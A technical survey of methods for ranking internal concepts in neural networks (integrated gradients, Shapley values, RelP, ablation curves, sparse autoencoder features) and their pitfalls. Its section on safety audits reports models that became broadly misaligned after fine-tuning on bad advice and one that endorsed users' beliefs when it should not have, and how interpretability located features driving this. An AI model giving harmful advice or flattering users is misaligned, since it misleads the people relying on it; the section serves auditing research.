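A concept's Shapley value is the average effect of switching it from its reference value to its actual value, taken over every order in which the concepts can be switched. "Capital city" and "France" therefore each get half of the minimum, 0.5, and the resulting ranking beats random order on both curves.

The random baseline measurements can also be used to estimate Shapley values. If the ablation value equals the reference point and the random curves include every k, a concept's estimated Shapley value is the average drop when it is removed. With 50 active concepts and 100 random orders, this takes 5,000 forward passes, while integrated gradients might take 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues also objected that these orders produce mixtures of actual and reference values unlike anything in training, an objection that applies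 equally to the ablation test.

Shapley values do not solve the redundancy problem. Only the first of the ten redundant concepts to be switched changes the output, and each comes first in a tenth of the possible orders. Each therefore gets a score of 0.2, the same as with integrated gradients, and the eleventh concept still ranks first.

### Noise from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients is meant to avoid saturation by including the part of the path where the output still changes, but it also includes the flat part, where the gradients for individual concepts can still be large. Suppose both concepts' coefficients rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, and over the last 70% of it one concept has a gradient of 3 and the other a gradient of −3. Their effects cancel, so the output stays constant over that stretch, but the stretch still adds 2.1 to one score and subtracts 2.1 from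 the other. The scores still add up to the right total, so the completeness check can't detect these changes.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters for image classifiers. They split the path where the logit first passes 90% of its total change, which for Inception-v3 was at α = 0.28 on average. By completeness, the pixel scores from the first, steep part add up to 90% of the change and those from the second, flat part to 10%. Yet the scores from the flat part were about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude. They added up to only 10% because large positive and negative scores cancelled. The ratio was about 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 to 1.8 for VGG-19. The final pixel scores resembled those from the flat part (cosine similarity 0.88 for Inception-v3) more than those from the steep part (0.63).

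Large gradients on a flat stretch may not be noise, because the output can be flat along the path and still be sensitive to a single pixel. Miglani and colleagues therefore also tested the rankings by ablation. They removed pixels from lowest-ranked to highest and then from highest to lowest, and measured the area between the two curves. For Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 with scores from the steep part, 0.249 with the whole path and 0.157 with the flat part, and the order was the same for the other two networks. Even the worst ranking did better than its own reversal, so an experimenter who had tested only that one might have accepted it.

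Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the steep part. It leaves out a tenth of the total and gives no credit to a concept that acts only after the output first passes the 90% mark, such as one that pulls the output back down late on the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise concentrates on gradients from the stretch where the logit rises. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *IG2* (2024) replace the straight line with a path adapted to the model, which leaves the flat area sooner. The drawback for concepts is that the path can determine how redundant concepts share the credit, as in the conductance example.

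Some noise also comes from the many kinks in a deep network. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) compared gradients with random noise in networks with a single input and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and found that a deep network's gradient can vary like white noise as the input changes. Averaging over nearby points removes some of this noise, but *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) found that the points must be far enough apart. With a noise scale of 0.001 or less, most of them stay inside the same linear region and have the same gradient. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes another option, which is to average the integrated gradients scores over several random paths.

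These experiments scored pixels, whereas a path that starts at a hidden layer passes only through the layers after it, so the problem should be smaller for concepts close to the output. The experimenter can check by plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path, as Miglani and colleagues recommend. If the gradient stays large where the output is flat, it is worth computing a second ranking from only the part of the path where the output changes steeply, and comparing it with the first.

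### When more steps do not help

A sharp peak in the gradient can also fall between two integration steps. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the total change in the output for the language models BERT and RoBERTa on text classification. With the large version of BERT, more than 60 of 100 news articles reached a gap of 5% or less within 100 steps, and 98 did within 1,000. But at 5,000 steps some articles still had gaps above 700%. These percentages may be so large partly because Makino and colleagues divide the gap by the total change in the output, which can be small.

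The gap did not shrink steadily either. On one input it was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870, because the gradient was close to zero along most of the path and changed sharply in a few narrow places. The 870-step grid happened to hit a peak that the 270-step grid missed. In the examples that Makino and colleagues inspected, the error was concentrated in a few words. An error like this could wrongly put a single concept at the top of a ranking.

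Makino and colleagues recommend choosing the number of steps for each input, for example by doubling it until the error settles. If the gap fluctuates, it may fall below 5% by luck, so stopping the first time it does is risky. Requiring a small gap and the same top concepts at two successive step counts is safer. Singhi and Swain (*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, 2024) place the steps more carefully instead of adding more, and report insertion scores up to 20% better, or up to four times less computation.

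Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, try to remove the noise from each integration step and report large gains for three variants of integrated gradients. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, re-examine IDGI and raise critical questions about its theory.

### The impossibility theorems

Even an exact score doesn't show whether strengthening a concept slightly would raise or lower the output. For example, models A and B might each have one concept, with a coefficient of 2 and a reference value of 0. In model A, the output rises from 0 to 2.5 as the coefficient goes from 0 to 1.5, then keeps rising with a slope of 1. In model B, it rises from 0 to 3.5 over the same range, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 3 at the actual coefficient, so by completeness the concept scores 3 in both, but a slight increase in the coefficient raises A's output and lowers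 B's.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. It covers every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. They make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously in some range around its actual value, and the reference point lies outside the part of that range the user is asking about. In the example, the user asks about coefficients between 1.5 and 2.5, and the reference value is 0.
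- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the actual value and any number φ, there is a model with that behaviour in which the feature's score is φ. The proof adjusts the model outside this nearby range until the score equals φ, as in the example, where A and B reach the same output of 3 in different ways.

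It follows that no rule based on the scores can reliably separate two behaviours. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether a model is of type A or type B. Let the specificity be the probability of recognizing a type A model and the sensitivity the probability of recognizing a type B model, each for the least favourable model of its type. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so the best guaranteed performance is no better than guessing. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that strengthening a concept raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that small changes in the concept leave the output unchanged.

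The theorem covers only the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that attribution scores are more reliable for trained networks. They prove that for simple functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random a, under a mild condition on the reference points, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

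### What a test with a stated intervention escapes

The theorems do not apply to questions about the reference value itself. In the example with models A and B, setting the coefficient to 0 lowers the output by 3 in both, as the score predicts. They also don't apply in the last layer, where the logit is linear in the coefficients and the scores correctly predict the effect of every change.

In deeper layers, the scores still do not reliably predict the effect of removing a concept. "France" scored 0, which correctly predicts that reducing its coefficient from 3 to 2.7 has no effect, but removing it does have an effect. With several concepts, completeness only guarantees that the scores add up to the effect of removing all of them together.

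A deletion curve avoids the difficulty because it measures the model's output instead of inferring it. If experimenters state which concepts they removed and what they replaced them with, each point on the curve shows how the model responds to that specific intervention. A curve from zero ablation doesn't show what would happen if researchers steered the model by doubling the top concept's coefficient. They have to run that experiment separately.

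Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend evaluating the model repeatedly at the values in question. They prove that this works if the output can't change too abruptly, but the evaluations needed grow exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. Testing one specified replacement takes a single evaluation.

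### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no ablation. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed the attributions again. If the attributions hardly change, they can't explain what the network has learned. A method that only traces the outlines of objects in a photograph would fail this check, even if its pictures look convincing.

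To apply the check to concept scores, the experimenter can randomise only the layers after the dictionary. This changes the gradients but leaves the coefficients the same. Randomising the earlier layers would change the activations, and the dictionary would no longer fit them.

The coefficients alone can determine much of the ranking. Suppose four concepts have coefficients of 40, 10, 2 and 0.5. With average gradients of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 0.2 in the trained network, their scores are 4, 5, 2 and 0.1. With average gradients of −0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.5 in a randomised network, their scores are −12, 4, 0.4 and −0.25. Ranked by absolute score, the two lists differ only in the order of the top two concepts and have a rank correlation of 0.8, even though the randomised network has learned nothing. The correlation is 0.4 if the concepts are ranked by signed score.

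A high correlation here means that the ranking mostly reflects how strongly each concept is present. This is not necessarily a fault, since the coefficient is a legitimate part of the score. The experimenter should repeat the check with several random networks, compare the average gradients separately, and test whether the ranking does better than sorting by coefficient.

Passing the check is weak evidence that the order is right. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass, because its scores would change completely after randomisation. The check is still useful for rejecting rankings that ignore the later layers.

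### Split features

A ranking also depends on how the dictionary divides up the activation. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for "dog" that scores 3, and another splits it into ten features that are active together and score 0.3 each. Another concept that scores 1 in both ranks below "dog" in the first dictionary but above all ten dog features in the second. The model is the same in both cases, and both deletion curves can beat their random baselines.

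If the split features stand for breeds, usually only one of them is active in a given photograph. The ranking for a single photograph then changes little, because "poodle" gets the whole score that "dog" would have had. Averaging over many photographs, however, divides the score among the breeds, and all of them may fall below the rival.

A related fault is absorption, where other features partly capture a concept that should belong to one main feature. A "dog" feature might not activate on poodles because the "poodle" feature already captures that information. The "dog" feature's coefficient on a photograph of a poodle is then 0, so it scores 0 from a reference point of zero, although the model may well use the fact that the animal is a dog. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that training on more data did not consistently reduce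 absorption.

In the last layer, the deletion curve can't detect a bad dictionary. The proof that integrated gradients gives the best possible order there holds for any set of directions, including random ones, so a ranking of meaningless concepts can still get a perfect result on the test.

### Features that change with the training run

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random seeds learn partly different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a feature from one has the same effect as removing its closest counterpart from the other. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, paired their features by direction, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

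error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would barely pass.

| Model and layer | Features | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
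| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

These rates are far above chance. When Li shuffled the pairs, none of 4,608 passed, and no feature passed when its counterpart came from an autoencoder with random directions. Pairs with similar directions can still fail, because the two features can be active on different parts of an image. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that agreed closely in direction failed for this reason.

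Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a combination of features from the second autoencoder. In the third setting, the most flexible combination, a weighted sum of all that autoencoder's features, raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered if both the direction that detects it and the direction it adds closely matched those of its counterpart. For one type of autoencoder, training on 5 million tokens recovered only 2% of the features, and training on 50 million recovered 29%. Even the smallest training set gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. In one pair with medium agreement, one feature responded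 to medical words and its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Rankings from different dictionaries can therefore all have good deletion curves but put different concepts at the top. Neither experiment compared attribution rankings, so how often this happens is unknown. An experimenter can find out by training two or three autoencoders, ranking the features of each, and checking whether removing each one's top features has the same effect on the output. Li found that comparing what two features add to the activation, without running the later layers, predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

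The less stable features may also matter less. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that features that change with the seed carry little predictive information, but that the subspaces they occupy recur across seeds. For such features, ranking and removing the whole subspace makes more sense.

### Optimising the curve directly

If a good ranking is defined as one with a low deletion area or a high insertion area, a computer can search for the ranking with the best area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this for images. It trains a second network to rank the pixels so that the top k reproduce the original model's output as closely as possible. The value of k is drawn at random each time, and averaging the closeness over k gives the area under the insertion curve. The original model stays fixed, and the trained second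 network ranks the pixels in a single pass.

Møller and colleagues report that their rankings are more faithful on average than those of other methods, as expected from training on the measure of faithfulness. Their rankings also did well on criteria outside the training objective, including the randomised-weights check and stability under small changes to the image.

They also state that the order with the best area gives the best set of features at every size only if the best set of n + 1 features always contains the best set of n. The "Paris" example violates this condition. The best single concept to keep is "place name", with an output of 0.2, but the best pair is "capital city" and "France", with an output of 1. The order with the largest insertion area starts with one of that pair, so its first concept is useless by itself.

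Optimising the insertion curve doesn't necessarily optimise the deletion curve, or vice versa. Møller and colleagues derive that the areas under the two curves add up to 1 if both tests use the same replacement, but their formula for the deletion curve removes the least important features first. Under the usual definition, which removes the most important features first, the "Paris" ranking could have the best area for one curve and the worst for the other.

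### Pathway rerouting

An optimised ranking can also score well for the wrong reason. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched for pixel masks that raise the insertion curve as far as possible. Their method had the highest insertion scores on every architecture they tested. But the highlighted pixels were scattered fragments, and the search could make a classifier recognise the target class in an all-black image.

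Zhang and McMillan suspected that the selected pixels produced the right answer through other hidden features than the complete image does, which they call pathway rerouting. To test this, they switched off the channels, or groups of hidden units, that supported the answer on the complete image. They removed the most damaging channel, then the next, until the probability of the answer had fallen below half. With these channels off, they measured the insertion curve again:

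ρ = insertion area with the channels off / insertion area with the channels on

For the optimised masks, ρ was about 0.79 to 0.82, so the partial images lost only about a fifth of their insertion score, even though the same channels account for more than half of the probability on the complete image. Most of the insertion score therefore didn't depend on the features behind the original answer.

A high ρ could also come from backup channels, if the network has them, because even a genuine ranking could then keep part of its score. Zhang and McMillan therefore use the same set of channels for every ranking and compare the hidden activations with those on the complete image. The optimised masks differed strongly from the original in this comparison too.

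Their remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the search by setting to zero any part of the gradient that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the complete image. The stricter version preserves the original activations best, while a looser one keeps more of the gain in insertion score.

Integrated gradients computes its scores without using the curve, so the method doesn't directly favor rerouting. Rerouting becomes a risk when someone uses the insertion score to pick the best of many variants, or as the only test of a new remedy for noise. To check a concept ranking for rerouting, the experimenter can record a later layer's activations while restoring the top concepts. If the logit recovers but the later activations don't move towards their original values, the model is reaching its answer by a different route.

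## Choosing between integrated gradients and other ranking methods

Integrated gradients is one of several ways to rank concepts before testing the ranking by ablation. This table gives the cost of the main alternatives for one example with n active concepts, where m is the number of integration steps:

| Method | What a concept's score measures | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
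| Activation | Its coefficient | 1 | 0 |
| Probe or correlation | How well its coefficient predicts the output across many prompts | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times coefficient | Its effect if the gradient stayed constant | 1 | 1 |
| RelP | The same, with a simplified gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Its share of the change along a path | m | m |
| Removing each concept in turn | The drop when it alone is missing | n + 1 | 0 |

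Using a counterfactual prompt as the reference point requires an extra forward pass, and training a probe also requires many other prompts. Language-model researchers call gradient times coefficient "attribution patching" because it approximates activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt.

A backward pass takes one to two times as much compute as a forward pass, so ten steps of integrated gradients take about as much compute as 20 to 30 forward passes. If fewer than about 20 concepts are active, removing them one at a time takes less compute and gives the exact effect of each removal.

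However, single removals miss redundant concepts, such as c1 and c2 in the four-concept example, which only integrated gradients credits. In the "Paris" example, integrated gradients misses "France", but a single removal finds it.

### How RelP changes the gradient

Jafari and colleagues introduced RelP, short for relevance patching, in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time. RelP runs the model forward as usual but simplifies the backward pass. It treats these quantities as constants, fixed at their values for the current input:

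- the number that normalization divides the activation by
- the attention pattern
- the factor σ(x) in SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that computes x·σ(x)

RelP also halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, because otherwise it would count the product twice. For x·x at x = 3, the gradient is 6, so gradient times input is 18, twice the actual product, 9.

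The normalization example from the discussion of self-repair, with an activation of (3, 4), a divisor of 3.54 and a logit of 1.98, shows what RelP can correct. With zero as the reference point, the scores are:

| Method | Score of the 3 | Score of the 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| RelP | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.98 |
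| Removing each in turn | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.13 |

Scaling the whole activation doesn't change the logit, so the scores from ordinary gradients sum to zero. Ordinary gradients also give the 4 a negative score, although removing it lowers the logit. RelP gets both signs right because it holds the divisor at 3.54. But it overstates the effect of removing either number, because the real divisor shrinks when one is removed.

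RelP's scores add up to the output when the reference point is zero, but not in general. For example, if x moves from 1 to 3, x·x rises by 8, but RelP multiplies half the gradient by the change in x and gets 3 × 2 = 6. RelP also doesn't solve saturation. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it gives x a score of 0, just as the plain gradient does. Because its rules apply to particular operations, two networks that always give the same output can get different scores, which violates implementation invariance.

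### Eight methods on an image classifier

Fel and colleagues compared eight ways of ranking concepts in ResNet50. They extracted the concepts by non-negative matrix factorization after each of four blocks of layers, for ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients used 30 steps from a reference point of zero. Other methods averaged the gradient over 30 noisy copies of the coefficients, removed each concept in turn, or masked concepts at random and measured how much of the variation in the output each concept accounted for.

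The average scores improved in later blocks, but Fel and colleagues don't give scores for the individual methods in the text. They justify integrated gradients mainly with the last-layer theorem, which applies equally to gradient times coefficient, a method that needs one gradient instead of 30.

Their formulas for the last layer also show which methods to avoid. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input ignores how strongly a concept is present, just as the plain gradient does. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies, gives every concept a score of zero because the gradient is constant. Their formula for integrated gradients is mistakenly half of gradient times coefficient, when the two are equal in a linear layer. The missing factor of 2 doesn't change the ranking, but the halved scores would fail the completeness check.

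The comparison also shows that an image classifier may need only about 20 concepts per class, since K-means uses one concept per activation and 95% of its coefficients are zero. Removing each of 20 concepts takes 21 forward passes, while integrated gradients takes 30 forward and 30 backward passes.

### From feature circuits to a benchmark

Studies of language models differ in what they rank and which path they use. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank sparse autoencoder features, moving the activations of one layer from their values on a counterfactual prompt to their actual values. The same year, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov ranked the connections between large components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks. They moved the model's input instead, a shortcut that Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs.

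*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains the standard method names. Node attribution patching scores components, and edge attribution patching scores the directed connections between them. The suffix "IG" means that the method averages gradients along a path, which the paper describes as an improvement over a single gradient.

The *MIB* benchmark by Mueller and colleagues made it possible to check such claims on common tasks. Arora and colleagues took its published results for Llama 3.1 and added RelP. The score is again how far circuit faithfulness deviates from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. The tasks are completing names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and easy and hard science questions:

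| Ranked items and method | Names | Arithmetic | Choice | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, one gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Connections, IG on the input path | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Connections, IG on the layer path | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Connections, RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
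| Components, one gradient | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Components, IG | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Averaging gradients improved the ranking of components but, on the whole, not the ranking of connections. For connections, a single gradient did slightly better than either form of integrated gradients and used a fraction of the compute. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark, but its average is level with that of the single gradient, and they reported the best of several RelP variants. Whether components or connections were ranked made far more difference than which method was used.

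### The current leader

Mueller and colleagues also set up a public leaderboard that scores submissions on a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the benchmark, combining the rankings of several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

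Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report first place on the leaderboard for a method that learns the ranking by training. Every component has a score, and all scores start at zero. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a number k at random, and a pair of prompts.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher weights for higher scores.
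3. Run the model on the original prompt, mixing each component's value with its value from the counterfactual prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the original value, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
4. Measure how well the model still prefers the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve this.

Since k changes from step to step, the scores have to work for both small and large circuits. The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All the weights start equal, so changing k moves every component along the straight line between its two values. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that one plain training step gives, on average, the same scores as integrated gradients with some parts of the path weighted more than others, shifted by a constant. Further steps correct the ranking using the outputs of partly ablated models.

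They report an average leaderboard score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the circuit faithfulness curve, and a circuit that matched the full model at every size would get about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that suppress it. Their faithfulness would differ from 1 by at least 4.6 on average, so they would do very badly on the measure in the table above. The method is good at finding components that produce the answer, but the resulting circuits do not closely reproduce the full model's behaviour.

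Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves point out that small circuits have little effect on this score. The horizontal axis is linear, so circuits with at most 1% of the components take up only 1% of it, while a random order gets about 0.25 just from the half of the axis where circuits contain most of the components. They add a measure on a logarithmic axis, based on how often the circuit prefers the right answer. They report that their method also does well on this measure, including for sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, where they scored the error term separately.

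For these finer-grained rankings, training ran for 5,000 steps per task. Each ranking applies to a whole task, not to a single input. Because the training objective is essentially an insertion curve, pathway rerouting is a risk.

### Ten gradients against one

The closest comparison between integrated gradients and RelP for internal concepts uses verb agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons and sparse autoencoder features on 300 training pairs per task and tested the rankings on 40 held-out pairs. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes per example, while RelP needed one.

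RelP did better in almost every setting, including on neurons inside the MLP blocks, where it reached its near-perfect circuit scores with about 200 neurons. It also made circuits of MLP outputs or residual-stream neurons more faithful. It helped only slightly with sparse autoencoder features of the MLP outputs, and not at all with features of the residual stream. An experimenter whose dictionary covers the residual stream therefore has little reason to expect better results from switching to RelP.

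RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when there were no paired prompts and the reference point was therefore zero. This held under both mean and zero ablation. Part of the gap may be due to the problems normalization causes for paths that start at zero. Integrated gradients also used only ten steps, which is few, and more steps might have narrowed the gap.

Arora and colleagues tested a RelP ranking in another way, in a case study that asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires working out Texas first and then Austin. They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. With the "Texas" group suppressed, the model still named state capitals, but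 of other states. These results support the group labels, but they don't test the order of the full ranking, because people chose the 23 neurons by hand.

### Probes against gradients

Many researchers choose features by how closely their strength follows the output across prompts, and then test them by intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example where this fails. Suppose two features always have the same strength, but only the second affects the model's output. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first has no effect. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because the two features would have equal strength on those too.

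Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which activations on natural prompts never vary, many possible models fit the recorded activations and outputs but respond differently to the intervention. No statistic computed from these records can therefore determine the size or even the sign of the effect. The gradient can determine both, at least for small changes, because it is computed from the model itself.

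They tested this on sparse autoencoders for four models, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals, antonyms and arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. The gradient prediction multiplies the change the ablation makes by the gradient at the input, without any path, so it is a form of attribution patching and not integrated gradients. The probe prediction multiplies the change by the slope of a regression of the output on the feature's strength at the last token. Among single-feature ablations that changed the output, the predictions had the right sign in these shares of cases:

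| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures are below chance (50%) partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for features that are active only earlier in the prompt. In the first three models, about a third of the selected features had a gradient effect, but the probe predicted little or no effect for them. Probes that average over all positions mostly fix this problem, but they still overstate the effects.

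The difference also matters for choosing features. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues strengthened or weakened features by their maximum observed activation and checked which method had ranked first the feature that changed the output most. The gradient did so in 16 combinations, the probe in 1, and a statistical test of importance called FDFI in 3. They then used each method to choose up to ten features per task and ablated those features together on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients for every model and task, even after adjusting for how far each ablation moved the activation. Their average effect was also larger than that of the FDFI sets in three of the four models.

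The gradient also predicts the effect of strong steering poorly. At five times the maximum activation, the real effect differed from its prediction by more than half in most cases. Averaging gradients along the path could help at such strengths, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

### Removing many features together

Integrated gradients has its clearest advantage over a single gradient when an intervention is large. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied how removing features in one layer changes the features in the next. The autoencoders keep only the features with the highest encoder scores, for example 16 out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. In 74–89% of cases, removing one earlier feature changed which later features were kept.

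The usual way to predict the effect of removing a coefficient is to multiply it by its gradients and assume that the same later features stay active. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new score of every later feature and then selects the highest-scoring ones again. For single removals in Pythia-70M, the margin graph lowered the typical error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error of predicting no change.

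The advantage shrank as Li removed more features together. With 16 features removed from this model, selecting again gave an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the usual prediction's 0.631. Combining integrated gradients with the new selection kept the error at or below 0.124 for every number of features up to 16. In autoencoders that Li trained separately, the error of the same combination never exceeded 0.0043, while that of the margin graph reached 0.458.

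This accuracy follows from completeness, because the path ends at the activation with all the chosen features removed. But the calculation takes five derivatives for each set of features, while running the layer once with those features removed gives the exact answer. Li found that rerunning was also faster than the margin graph at the usual number of interventions. On a data-centre processor, 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds by rerunning and 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph.

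Better predictions of the next layer's coefficients, which the experiment measured, did not mean better predictions of the model's answer. On a verb agreement task, Li put the predicted coefficients back into the model and kept the old error term. The margin graph's average error in the logit difference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual prediction and 0.237 for predicting no change. In the real model, changes in the error term largely cancel the jumps caused by features entering and leaving.

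### Rankings in safety audits

Researchers at OpenAI have used these rankings to look for the causes of bad behaviour. In earlier work, they compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked features by how much their activations changed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used this method on features that became weaker after training on bad advice. Several were related to the persona of a helpful assistant, and interventions linked them to aligned behaviour. Ranking by activation change can therefore find influential features, but it requires two closely related models, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

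Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead rank features within one model. They sample answers to the same prompt until they have one with the behaviour and one without. For each token, a feature's score is

score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation, ā its average over a large set of prompts, d the feature's direction, and g the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable, so a positive score means the feature made the answer more likely. They average the score over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one, and average over all pairs.

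This is gradient times coefficient with the mean as the reference point, except that it uses the activation's projection on the direction d instead of the autoencoder's coefficient. Projections on overlapping directions can count the same part of the activation more than once, as with concept activation vectors. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an autoencoder with 2 million features, so removing each feature separately would take 2 million forward passes per answer. They note that the approximation is poor where the output has saturated, and suggest using integrated gradients or a method like RelP there.

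One model they examined had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They used integrated gradients on 35 pairs of answers to rank its features, then tested the top 100. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and strengthened it in a separate, aligned model. They then sampled new answers and had GPT-5 grade them. Compared with the top 100 features by activation difference, more of these features changed the rate of misaligned answers, and the average change was larger. The plots also mark the typical range for random features. A second case, with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, gave the same result.

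The top feature was the same in both cases. It was most active on emotionally charged political writing, and strengthening it made the answers provocative and aggressive. It also had the strongest steering effect of all the tested features on both behaviours, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Steering and a random comparison make this much better evidence than readable labels alone. But steering shows what a feature can cause when someone changes it strongly, which may differ from what it contributed to the original answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also tested the features one at a time, so their results support the choice of the top 100 features more than their order. An auditor would still need a deletion curve to find out whether these features together explain the behaviour.

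### Matching the method to the task and budget

For a linear last layer, gradient times coefficient is enough, because integrated gradients gives identical scores. If an earlier layer has no more than a few dozen active concepts, it is practical to remove each one separately, and the experimenter should also remove groups of similar concepts to detect redundancy.

With thousands of features, it makes sense to start with a method that needs only one backward pass. RelP is worth trying on language models built like Llama, especially for neurons inside the MLP blocks or when the reference point is zero. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical methods, the usual procedure for circuits is to rank the connections by attribution and then confirm the top ones by patching or ablation. When gradients are unavailable, activations and probes are useful for making a first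 list of features, but the experimenter has to test each feature by intervening on it.

Integrated gradients is worth the extra passes when the output may have saturated or when the planned ablation is a large change. The experimenter can first compare its ranking with a single-gradient ranking on a few examples. If the top concepts are the same and the deletion curves agree, a single gradient is enough for the rest. For a whole task, when thousands of passes are feasible, learning the scores may produce smaller circuits, provided that the final test uses new examples and a measure the training did not optimise.

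If the question is what happens when a particular set of concepts is removed, no ranking is necessary, since one forward pass answers it.

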